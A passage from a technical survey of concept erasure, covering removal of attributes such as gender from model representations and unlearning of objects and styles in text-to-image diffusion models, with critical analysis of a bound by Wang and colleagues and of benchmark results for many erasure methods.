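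He and colleagues measured both effects on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to remove was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After LEACE, a linear classifier's score for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Much of the information about the diagnosis therefore remained, but in a form linear classifiers couldn't use. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit.

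A proposed version of LEACE removes the concept only within each task label. Applied to the nurses and mechanics, it would return (0.8o, o). This keeps occupation intact and reveals nothing more about gender than occupation does, but anyone can still guess gender correctly 90 percent of the time. On the X-rays, the linear score for the diagnosis recovered to 0.865. The attacker's score hardly changed, at 0.767, so the representation became more useful without hiding the concept any better.

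A developer has to know what a request to remove gender means before choosing between these methods, because it can reasonably mean different things. A recruiter who has to consider occupation might accept that gender can be guessed from it, as long as the representation doesn't make the guesses more accurate. A person who wants to keep their gender secret would not accept those guesses at all.

### What LEACE does and doesn't promise

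LEACE does exactly what Belrose and colleagues prove, but they say that they studied only linear erasure. They conjecture that it isn't feasible to block every non-linear classifier without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Neural networks are non-linear, so later layers may be able to recover a concept that was linearly erased from an earlier one.

Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE to every layer in turn, to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. The loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Heavy damage is unsurprising because parts of speech are so interconnected with the rest of language. An older method that also guarantees linear guardedness raised the loss to 3.24,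 so methods with the same guarantee can cause very different amounts of collateral damage, and making the smallest change is an advantage.

The guarantee also applies only to the data used to calculate the edit. He and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. On the data used for the edit, linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5. On new photographs, they averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. Linear classifiers could therefore recover little about the attribute from new photographs, but the neural networks recovered enough that it would be wrong to describe the attribute as gone.

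The biographies label everyone as female or male, so the proof covers only that division. It doesn't rule out a linear classifier that picks out non-binary people, whose biographies might differ from the others in some other direction. The theorem works for any number of categories, and LEACE makes their averages equal by removing at most one fewer direction than there are categories. Adding a third label would therefore extend the proof to non-binary people, but if the group were small, the estimate of its average would be poor. A similar problem arose for He and colleagues with patients who had a tube but no collapsed lung. They had only about 100 images of such patients from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions, and the guarantee held only approximately for new patients.

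### Hiding gender from non-linear classifiers

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes removal that also works against non-linear classifiers as largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures how much useful information such removal loses. Its method, Obliviator, did better on representations from more capable language models, which the paper attributes to those models keeping different concepts more separate. This fits evidence from the Wikipedia models, where biology was easier to remove when it was less entangled.

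*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports a better trade-off. Its method trains one network to compress the original representation into a new one and a second network to reconstruct the original from it. The second network also receives the person's gender as input, so the new representation doesn't need to contain it. Training penalizes any statistical dependence between the new representation and gender, linear or not, to push out the remaining gender information.

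On the BERT biographies, this reduced the accuracy of non-linear classifiers at predicting gender to about 56 percent, roughly chance, while accuracy on profession was about 74 percent. At the same level of removal, Obliviator's accuracy on profession was 56 percent, or 61 percent when its training used the profession labels. Simai and colleagues made these comparisons themselves. On representations from a LLaMA model, they kept accuracy on profession at about 81 percent, but accuracy on gender was about 63 percent.

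Simai and colleagues also prove that their method would be perfect under ideal conditions, one of which is that gender is independent of everything else in the representation. Biographies don't meet this condition, because profession depends on gender. In a simulation with a four-category concept, they gradually made one of three other quantities depend on the concept. Their method kept the concept hidden throughout and preserved the two independent quantities almost perfectly, but it lost more of the third as the dependence grew. A better method can't avoid this loss, because the third quantity increasingly reveals the concept.

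The smallest possible loss can be calculated for the nurses and mechanics. If a representation hides gender completely, any guess of occupation based on it must be "nurse" equally often for women and men. But 90 percent of the women are nurses, compared with 10 percent of the men. If the guess is "nurse" for half of each group, it must be wrong for at least 40 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men. Any other share gives an average error at least as high. Guesses based on such a representation can therefore be right for no more than 60 percent of people, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Gender and occupation are less closely linked in most real collections of biographies, so more information about occupation can survive, but any link between them makes perfect accuracy impossible.

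## Dogs, horses and castles: a measured limit on clean erasure

In the example of nurses and mechanics, the correlation between gender and occupation sets an exact limit on what can survive removal. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, try to supply a comparable figure, which nobody has had, for concepts such as a horse and a donkey in an image generator. They measure how much concepts overlap inside a text-to-image model and claim to prove that this overlap sets a minimum on the damage thorough erasure causes.

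### How a prompt steers an image

Most of their experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, here over 50 steps. At each step, a network called the U-Net predicts the noise ε in the current noisy image x. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which enter the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. For each part of the image, these layers calculate how relevant each word is and mix in the words' vectors accordingly.

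The software runs the U-Net once with the prompt c and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon(x)+\alpha\,[\varepsilon(x,c)-\varepsilon(x)]$$

Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for one number in the image without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "horse". With α at 7.5, the software uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45, which pushes the image strongly towards a horse.

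Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reverse this push. Their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), keeps a frozen copy of the model, with weights θ*, and trains a second copy until its prediction for the target's name matches

$$\varepsilon_{\theta}(x,c)\leftarrow\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\,[\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x,c)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x)]$$

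where η sets the strength. In the example, with η at 1, the new prediction for "horse" is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The software then uses 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05, so the word "horse" steers the image away from horses. ESD needs only the target's name, because the frozen model supplies everything else.

Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent, and its accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. French horns almost disappeared (99.6 to 0.4 percent), but accuracy on the other objects fell by 26 points. Churches mostly remained (73.8 to 54.2 percent), sometimes losing only details such as their crosses. The ten objects, which include a golf ball, a parachute and a fish, are not closely related, so the test couldn't measure how erasure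 affects similar concepts. *CRCE* (2025) identifies ESD's neglect of related concepts as its key limitation.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace the training with a closed-form edit, UCE. It changes the matrices W that carry the prompt's vectors into the cross-attention layers, and chooses the new W to minimise

$$\sum_{c\in E}\lVert Wc-v_c^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c\in P}\lVert Wc-W_{\text{old}}\,c\rVert^2$$

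E is the list of concepts to edit, v* is the output that each should now produce (for instance, the output for an empty prompt), and P is the list of concepts to preserve.

The list P can make a large difference. Let "horse" be the vector (1, 0) and "donkey" (0.8, 0.6), which have the same cosine of 0.8 as in the earlier example with arrows. Suppose W starts by leaving every vector unchanged and the new output for "horse" should be zero. The smallest edit that achieves this shortens "donkey" to (0, 0.6). But with "donkey" in P, there is a W that sends "horse" to zero and leaves "donkey" exactly as it was:

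$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 4/3\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

This W turns the vector (0, 1) into (1.33, 1), so protecting the donkey has moved the distortion to a concept on neither list.

### A horse without the word

Wang and colleagues tested prompts that leave out the target's name. They searched image captions for words that often accompany "horse", such as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack", and used them to write prompts like "A jockey at the racetrack". The unmodified model drew a horse for 75.5 percent of these prompts.

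After ESD, 20 percent of prompts that named a horse still produced one, as did 33.5 percent of the context prompts. Most neighbours, such as donkeys and zebras, survived. Wang and colleagues measure this as neighbour preservation, the classifier's accuracy on pictures of neighbours after erasure divided by its accuracy before. ESD scored 81 percent.

STEREO, a more aggressive method, reduced recovery from context to 7.5 percent but preserved only 15 percent on neighbouring concepts. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (*STEREO*, 2025) designed it to resist users who look for unusual prompts that bring back an erased concept. The method first searches for such prompts itself, as new word vectors that make the model draw the target, then trains the model once to suppress those it found. Srivatsan and colleagues describe the method as largely preserving the model's usefulness, but *SuMa* (2025),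 which proposes a competing method, finds that STEREO's resistance comes with lower image quality.

Part of ESD's leakage comes from the choice of layers to train. Gandikota and colleagues found that cross-attention layers respond to the words in the prompt, while other layers help to draw a car even when the prompt doesn't contain the word "car". They therefore recommended training the other layers to erase whole objects. The version that Wang and colleagues describe trains the cross-attention layers, so it would probably miss a horse that the word "jockey" brings in. However, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), training the other layers can significantly degrade the concepts that should remain.

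Recovery rates also depend on how strongly the context suggested the target before unlearning. The unmodified model drew a dog for 27 percent of dog-related context prompts and a castle for only 9.5 percent of castle-related ones. A recovery rate of 6.5 percent would be a large improvement for horses, but for castles it is about two-thirds of the original rate.

### Measuring the overlap

To measure overlap, Wang and colleagues reduce each prompt p to one vector, Φ(p), the average output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net, halfway through the 50 steps. A concept's activation region R is the set of these vectors for all prompts whose image contains the concept. They widen every region by a radius ρ and define the overlap coefficient of a target u as

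$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\big)}$$

This is the share of the target concept's region that other concepts also occupy. It ranges from 0, when no other concept overlaps the target, to 1, when other concepts cover its whole region.

Nobody can calculate such volumes in hundreds of dimensions, so they estimate κ from samples. They write 50 prompts for each concept from the same templates, changing only the concept word. They choose the neighbours from ten plausible candidates, keeping those whose average vectors are closest to the target's. They then set ρ to the median distance between two of the target's own samples and calculate the fraction of target samples that have a neighbour's sample within that radius. The estimates are 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog.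 The number of neighbours matters little. For horse, using only mares as neighbours gives 0.78, adding ponies raises it to 0.81, and adding five more neighbours doesn't change it.

κ can be high even when the model distinguishes the two concepts. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first represents the scene and is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the second is 0 for a horse and 1 for a donkey. Two random horse prompts typically differ by about 3 because their scenes differ, while a horse in a field is 1 away from a donkey in the same field. Every horse sample then has a donkey within the radius, so κ is 1, but the second number still separates all horses from all donkeys. Sharing the templates makes this more likely, since every horse prompt has a donkey prompt that is identical except for the animal.

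The estimate also depends on the layer and step measured. Across six layers, castle's overlap with its neighbours ranged from 0 to 0.39, and in one layer it exceeded cat's. At step 10 instead of 25, castle's overlap rose to 0.77. The ranking of targets varies much less than the values, and Wang and colleagues base their claims on the ranking.

### The bound

The theorem compares how robust an erasure is with how much it damages other concepts. Erasure is ε-robust if no prompt produces the target with a probability above ε. Damage, γ, is the average distance the edit moves the activations Φ(p) for prompts about other concepts. It doesn't count how many images of those concepts, such as donkeys, the edit has spoiled.

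The proof starts from two assumptions. Let g(θ, p) be the probability that a model with weights θ draws the target for prompt p, and let θ̂ be the weights after erasure.

- Smoothness: there is a constant L such that the probability changes by at most L times the distance between activations. This has to hold between prompts and also between the model before and after erasure.
- Minimum displacement: robust erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some positive distance Δ.

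From these, Wang and colleagues derive

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

If κ is above zero, then perfect erasure (ε = 0) and zero displacement of other concepts (γ = 0) are incompatible.

Before erasure, a horse prompt produces a horse with probability 1, and afterwards with probability at most ε. By the smoothness assumption, a fall of 1 − ε requires a displacement of at least (1 − ε)/L. Varying prompts in the unmodified model gave an L of about 0.174, so for ε = 0.05 the displacement must be at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. The second assumption is almost redundant, because smoothness already implies a minimum displacement.

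The other step of the proof applies the same displacement to a share κ of the prompts about other concepts, because those concepts occupy a share κ of the target's region. For horse, the average displacement would have to be at least 0.81 × 5.5, or about 4.4.

### Where the proof falls short

Extending the displacement to other concepts requires a condition that Wang and colleagues state in an appendix and call mass-volume regularity. It says that at least a share κ of all prompts about other concepts produce activations inside the overlap. But κ is the share of the target's region that lies in the overlap, which doesn't determine the share of other concepts' prompts that produce activations there. Similarly, if 81 percent of a village's residents belong to a sports club, it doesn't follow that 81 percent of the country's club members live in the village.

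The paper's figures show how far apart the two shares can be. The experiments use 65 concepts, 64 besides horse. Horse's seven neighbours cover 78, 72, 66, 41, 38, 30 and 22 percent of the horse samples. If all regions had the same volume and prompts were spread evenly within them, about 5 percent (3.47/64) of the prompts about other concepts would fall inside the horse region. The proof requires 81 percent, so on these assumptions its minimum for horse is about 15 times too high. Averaged over only the seven neighbours, the share would be about 50 percent. A theorem about neighbours therefore looks possible, but it would need the share of the neighbours' prompts that fall in the target's region, which κ doesn't measure.

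The widened regions cause another problem. The minimum displacement applies to prompts that produce a horse, and the proof extends it to everything within the radius ρ "by continuity". But a continuous edit can move one point far and another point at distance ρ from it hardly at all. Two prompts with nearly the same Φ also differ in their words and in other layers, so an edit can affect them differently.

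Suppose the activation for "horse" is a distance δ from the activation for "donkey", and that the donkey prompt never produces a horse. The smoothness assumption then requires L to be at least 1/δ, so the displacement that the proof can guarantee is at most δ. An edit can move "horse" that far by mapping it onto "donkey". "Horse" would then produce donkeys, and prompts for donkeys would work as before. *SuMa* uses roughly this idea, mapping the target onto a nearby but distinct concept, and its examples include garbage trucks becoming semi-trailer trucks.

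Even a large displacement may not be visible, because the smoothness assumption limits how much the picture can change for a given movement but sets no minimum. When dog was the target, ESD moved the neighbours' activations by an average of 235 and STEREO by 257, yet ESD preserved 93.5 percent on neighbours and STEREO only 1.8 percent. For castle, ESD moved them further than STEREO did (128 against 76) and still preserved far more (83 percent against 32). Overlap at one layer therefore doesn't necessarily cause visible damage, and the size of the displacement predicts that damage poorly, presumably because the direction matters more.

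The assumptions also exclude some methods that work on ordinary prompts. For example, a filter that blanks any picture of a horse changes none of the model's activations. SEOT, which edits the prompt's vectors while the model runs, kept castles out of 98 percent of images generated from prompts that named one. Yet Wang and colleagues report that its effect was too small to detect at the layer where they measured displacement. They tested the smoothness assumption only within the original model, but the proof applies it between the original and edited models.

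There is good evidence for one part of the argument, that erasure spreads to similar concepts, as with aquarium fish and virology. Erasing horse moved neighbouring concepts at least as far as castles and cars under all six methods tested. TRUST, which trains only the neurons most associated with the target, moved horse prompts by 15.8, neighbours by 8.8 and unrelated concepts by 3.1. However, the proof doesn't establish how much of this spread is unavoidable.

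### Thirteen methods

The experiments don't depend on the proof. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen unlearning methods on five target concepts (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle). In the table, "erased" is the percentage of images generated from prompts naming the target in which the classifier doesn't detect it, and "preserved" is neighbour preservation, also in percent. Both are averages over the five targets, except for SAeUron, which has no castle result.

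| Method | How it works | Erased | Preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed-form edit | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | Edits the prompt's vectors at run time | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | Trains the target's name to steer away | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | Trains only target-related neurons | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EDiff | Balances removal and retention in training | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | Adds small gates and anchors other concepts | 99.6 | 71.9 |
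| AdvUnlearn | Trains against prompts that recover the target | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | Filters the prompt's vectors | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron | Switches off sparse-autoencoder features | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | Steers each denoising step away from the target | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | Trains only the most relevant weights | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | Repeats the closed-form edit on vectors that recover the target | 99.4 | 56.1 |
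| STEREO | Searches for recovery prompts, then suppresses them | 98.5 | 18.0 |

No method exceeds both 90 percent erasure and 80 percent preservation. TRUST comes closest, missing the preservation threshold by less than four points. Its preservation had a standard deviation of 9.1 across targets, so a different choice of five objects could easily have put it above 80 percent.

The paper's summary table and main text give STEREO an erasure of 99.8 percent, but its results for the five separate targets (100, 99.5, 100, 93 and 100) average 98.5. The summary's standard deviation of 3.1 fits these five results and would be impossible for five percentages averaging 99.8. The error is small, but correcting it makes the comparison with AdvUnlearn more informative, because both methods then have the same erasure figure. AdvUnlearn preserved 71.5 percent on neighbours, compared with 18.0 for STEREO,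 although more of its erased targets reappeared through context (9.0 percent against 3.5).

RECE and SLD both erased more than STEREO, leaked less through context (3.0 and 0.5 percent) and preserved about three times as much, so STEREO is not on the trade-off frontier. When STEREO erased horse, preservation of unrelated concepts such as cacti and jellyfish also fell, to 27 percent. Overlap with horses can hardly explain that drop, so much of STEREO's damage comes from the method, at least with the settings used here.

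UCE may have had some nearly clean results that its averages hide. Wang and colleagues publish results for each target for only seven of the thirteen methods, not including UCE. UCE's recovery from context averaged 10.5 percent with a standard deviation of 23.4, which is possible for five percentages only if one is about 52 and the other four are close to zero. Its preservation averaged 88.6 percent with a standard deviation of 25.1, which would fit four targets near 100 percent and one near 44. If that was the pattern, UCE stopped nearly all recovery from context and spared nearly all the neighbours for at least two of the four animals. It may still have failed on prompts that named those animals, since its average erasure was only 80.6 percent. Results for each target would settle this, and could provide a counterexample to the claim that highly entangled animals don't allow clean erasure.

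Rankings also change with the test. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), which used other objects, UCE erased the most and preserved the least, the opposite of its ranking here.

### Whether damage follows overlap

If overlap causes the damage, targets with a higher κ should lose more of their neighbours. The last three columns of this table give neighbour preservation in percent.

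| Target | κ | Neighbours found | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 32.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 27.6 | 72.4 | 87.4 |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 14.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 13.8 | 67.4 | 58.0 |
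| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 1.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 |

STEREO and AdvUnlearn follow the predicted order exactly. A random order of five targets would match it only once in 120 times, so this is unlikely to be chance. ESD shows no such pattern, and preserves most where κ is highest.

However, the list of neighbours suggests another explanation. All five of dog's neighbours are dogs, four of bear's five are bears, four of horse's seven are horses, and one of cat's five is a cat, while most of castle's are different kinds of building. The share of neighbours that belong to the target rises in the same order as κ. A method that removed dogs would have to remove labradors too, so STEREO's 1.8 percent on dog is close to a correct result, and ESD's 93.5 percent is mostly leakage. The test can't show whether STEREO's score falls because the representations overlap or because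 more of the neighbours are legitimate targets.

The problem remains with the five additional targets that Wang and colleagues tested: snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car. Their κ values range from 0.37 to 0.83, and nearly all their neighbours are kinds of the target. Preservation, averaged over four methods, fell steadily as κ rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8 percent. ESD on snake is one of only three results in the published breakdowns for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that pass both thresholds, with 97.9 percent erased and 81.3 percent preserved, but the concepts it preserved were cobras, pythons, boas and other snakes.

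The other two passes are on castle. AdvUnlearn erased every castle and scored 83 percent on preservation. SEOT scored 98 percent on both erasure and preservation, but its recovery from context fell only from 9.5 percent before erasure to 6.5 percent after, so most of the leakage remained.

A fairer test would count only donkeys, zebras and mules as horse's neighbours, and calculate κ from the same three animals. Individually, they cover 41, 30 and 22 percent of the horse samples. The published results average over all seven neighbours, so they don't show how STEREO affected these three as a group. Its pictures of donkeys and zebras were visibly worse, though.

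Wang and colleagues also check the theorem more quantitatively. They measure how far STEREO moved each target's neighbours, treat the bound as an equality and solve for L. L is between 0.0032 and 0.0035 for all five targets, which they interpret as a sign that STEREO operates at the bound. But an L calculated from the bound can't independently confirm it. A constant L means only that the displacement rose in proportion to κ. The four animals have nearly the same κ and nearly the same displacement (233 to 257), so the result depends largely on castle, where both are about a third as large.

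The two measurements also come from different layers, κ from the middle of the U-Net and displacement from a later one. With the paper's estimates of κ for the later layer, L would be 0.0015 for cat and 0.0050 for castle, a more than threefold difference. The constancy of L is therefore a consistency check that passes for one pair of layers but fails when both quantities come from the same layer.

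### Other models

SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4, has similar cross-attention layers, so Wang and colleagues could also estimate κ for it. They ran ESD on three targets.

| Target on SDXL | κ | Erased | Preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99 | 90.9 |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91 | 85.0 |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77 | 77.1 |

Preservation falls as κ rises, although three targets would fall into this order by chance one time in six. Cat and castle both pass the thresholds of 90 and 80 percent at κ values well above those at which any published breakdown for the older model passed. κ may help to rank targets within one model, but a value of 0.7 doesn't rule out a result that Wang and colleagues would count as clean. Castle's κ rose from 0.27 to 0.72 between the two models, so a developer can't reuse a value from one model for another.

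On FLUX, a newer generator with a different design, ESD's preservation score on neighbouring concepts was only 35.6 percent when erasing dog, 37.8 for cat and 40.5 for castle. Unrelated concepts scored at least 95 percent, so the damage was concentrated near the target. κ did not explain this pattern, because the closest available estimate was almost 1 for everything, even an airplane compared with a teapot, and 0 for all five targets in the text encoder alone. ESD's settings also differed between the three models, so its lower scores on FLUX may come partly from stronger or broader training.

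All these scores depend on an automatic classifier that assigns each image to one of 65 concepts. It classified 97 percent of images correctly in a check on the five targets, but distinguishing a dog from a castle is much easier than distinguishing a mare from a horse. On the unmodified model's images of neighbours and unrelated concepts, it chose the intended concept only about 70 percent of the time. If the classifier labelled an image a stallion after "horse" was erased, the image would count as a success.

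### Putting the donkey on the keep list

Erasure also damages similar concepts more than others in work that does not use κ. *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025) reports this disproportionate damage and claims that its method preserves similar concepts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that most benchmarks focus on how thoroughly a method erases and give little attention to similar but distinct concepts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) scores related and unrelated concepts separately, which makes the damage easier to see.

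Newer methods still have trouble with overlapping concepts. *HOSE* (2026) found cassette players hard to remove because the model represents them much as it represents other electronic devices. Erasing the tench, a freshwater fish, also suppressed watery backgrounds and repetitive textures.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is structural, but they ran UCE without the simplest available protection. They left the list P empty, so nothing in the calculation required it to preserve donkeys. The example with two vectors shows that a matrix can sometimes remove one concept and leave a listed neighbour untouched, even when the two are very similar. The fish classifier also kept most of its accuracy on neighbouring fish once the method had examples of them.

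*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compiles the list of neighbours automatically, which can fail when the target's name is ambiguous. For the dog breed "Chow", it returned people and restaurants with similar-sounding names, and the erasure didn't work until the request specified a dog.

An experiment with UCE could test whether related concepts are damaged because they were left off the list of concepts to preserve, P, or because of a structural limit on erasure. Researchers could erase "horse" with donkeys and zebras in P and mules left out, then measure how well the model still generates all three animals and whether context still brings horses back. If donkeys and zebras survived and mules did not, omission from the list would explain much of the damage. If donkeys and zebras also declined whenever the method blocked horses in racetrack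 scenes, that would support a structural limit much more strongly than the present proof does.

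## Red cars and Van Gogh: categories, attributes and associations

When Wang and colleagues erased "horse", they counted mares and foals among the neighbouring concepts the model should keep. Someone who asks for a model without horses presumably wants mares removed too. "Horse" names a category, and the developer has to work out which kinds, descriptions and associated things the request covers.

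### Red cars, red buses and vehicles

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) made such rules explicit by arranging their prompts as a tree. They took 79 kinds of object from MS-COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs that groups objects into 11 broad classes, such as vehicles and furniture. They described each object by size, colour and material, with three options for each attribute (for example red, green or blue) and the choice of leaving it out. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red metallic car", and 5,056 in all.

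Their rule is that erasing a concept should remove everything below it in the tree and nothing else, so erasing "red car" should spare red buses. They applied six methods to Stable Diffusion, including MACE, which trains a small set of extra weights for each target and merges it into the model, and SPM, which attaches small adapters. The table shows how often, in percent, an automatic classifier detected the concept being tested. The last column covers adjectives that end up on the wrong object.

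| Method | Target and its variants | Everything else | Adjective on the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

Even RECE left the target in nearly a quarter of the images. Failures became more common as the prompts moved further from the target's bare name. In one example, every method stopped the model from drawing "a bird", but all the edited models still drew a red bird. This is probably because the text encoder computes each word's vector in context, so the vector for "bird" after "red" differs slightly from the one the method edited. The request was clear, since a red bird is a bird. The methods also made the opposite error. After they erased "blue couch", none of the models could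 draw a blue chair, although the request did not include chairs.

The losses in the third column are surprisingly large. They were worst for objects closely related to the target, but most of the other objects are unrelated to it, so averages this low imply that unrelated objects were damaged too. Wang and colleagues found smaller losses for UCE, ESD and AdvUnlearn, even among concepts close to the target. The unusual prompts may explain part of the difference, because a model's ability to generate a small blue rubber elephant is probably easier to disrupt than its ability to generate an elephant.

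Erasing a whole class hardly worked. After each method was used to erase "vehicle", the classifier still detected a vehicle in 92 to 95 percent of the images from prompts for particular vehicles, compared with 96 percent before. For seven of the 11 classes, it still detected the class in at least 80 percent of images, whichever method was used. Saha and colleagues call these results alarming. A request to remove vehicles ordinarily covers bicycles, so a model that still draws them hasn't fulfilled the request. But the methods received only the word "vehicle", which the test prompts don't contain, and a developer could have supplied a list of vehicles as well.

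Listing a category's members seems to help, depending on how the method uses the list. The models still drew bear-like objects after Saha and colleagues erased all the variants of "teddy bear" at once, but none did after the variants were erased one by one. This comparison covers only whether the target was erased, and dozens of edits in a row may well do more harm to other concepts.

For some classes, someone would have to decide what the request means before writing a list. MS-COCO puts traffic lights and parking meters under "outdoor", teddy bears and toothbrushes under "indoor", and skateboards under "sports" rather than "vehicle". Hardly anyone who asked a developer to remove "indoor" would be thinking of toothbrushes. The methods suppressed "kitchen" and "indoor" the most, to between 57 and 66 percent, which the test counts as partial success. But the "kitchen" class includes forks,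 and if the person who asked to remove it had meant the room, losing the forks would be an unwanted side effect.

### The colour of a missing couch

The last column of the table comes from prompts that name two objects and give one an adjective, such as "a blue couch and a potted plant". Without any editing, Stable Diffusion gave the adjective to the wrong object in 35 percent of cases. After the methods erased the first object, the rate rose to between 52 and 61 percent. For example, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The model's cross-attention had moved "wooden" from the bench to the bird.

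Saha and colleagues conclude that effective erasure comes with this leakage. Their comparison of methods doesn't support a simple trade-off, because SPM erased the least on these prompts and leaked the most, while RECE erased the most and leaked less than four of the other methods.

It is also unclear what the model should have done. Once it can't draw a couch, the prompt contains a colour with nothing to apply it to, and a request to remove couches doesn't specify what should happen to that colour. The 35 percent is a poor baseline for this, because those images usually include a couch that can be coloured blue. A better baseline would be the unmodified model's response to a made-up noun, as in "a blue florp and a potted plant". If the plant turned blue about as often as it does after erasure, the leakage would be how this model handles any noun it doesn't know, and a model retrained without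 couches would probably do the same. A much lower rate would mean that the erasure causes the leakage.

### Whether a panda is a bear

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts chosen because they are hard to separate. They drew on ImageNet's hierarchy of categories and asked a language model for paraphrases of each target and for similar concepts. Erasing a target should also erase its paraphrases but leave the similar concepts intact. People then checked that image generators could draw each concept well, and another language model wrote prompts of varying length and style.

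Others would draw the boundaries in these lists differently. For the target "bear", the lists have polar bears removed and pandas kept, although a giant panda is a bear. They count "beagle" as a paraphrase of "dog", so a model that still draws beagles gets a lower score. Wang and colleagues put beagles among the neighbours of "dog", which a model should keep, so the same picture would have raised the model's score in their test.

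EraseBench covers four kinds of relation: objects that look alike, painters with similar styles, things that people name in pairs (such as lock and key), and a group called "subset-superset". This last group mostly contains sibling kinds, such as goldfish and guppies, so it provides little evidence about erasing a whole category. Each cell below gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the target, its paraphrases and the similar concepts. Receler adds small "eraser" layers and trains them against prompts meant to bring the target back.

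| Relation | No erasure | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking objects | 87 / 90 / 85 | 8 / 20 / 65 | 16 / 38 / 66 | 9 / 39 / 64 |
| Sibling kinds | 83 / 93 / 92 | 4 / 20 / 37 | 14 / 28 / 67 | 7 / 30 / 60 |
| Pairs | 88 / 90 / 89 | 10 / 13 / 58 | 11 / 29 / 71 | 9 / 28 / 65 |
| Painters | 72 / 81 / 69 | 9 / 45 / 23 | 20 / 37 / 49 | 15 / 37 / 27 |

All three methods removed the name much better than the paraphrases, as with the red birds. Removing one object in a pair also lowered the score on its partner, which is more surprising because a lock looks nothing like a key. With all three methods, the partner's score fell to between 65 and 80 percent of the original, about the same as for similar-looking objects. Shared contexts may entangle two concepts as strongly as a shared appearance does. But Amara and colleagues scored only related concepts in this way,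 so some of the loss could be general damage that would affect an unrelated concept, such as a teapot, equally.

The results for UCE show that much of the damage to pairs is avoidable. The partners scored 86 percent after unlearning, compared with 89 before, and the paraphrases fell to 31 percent. UCE's combined score implies that about 19 percent of the targets remained. On similar-looking objects, UCE removed too little, leaving 42 percent of the targets and 68 percent of the paraphrases.

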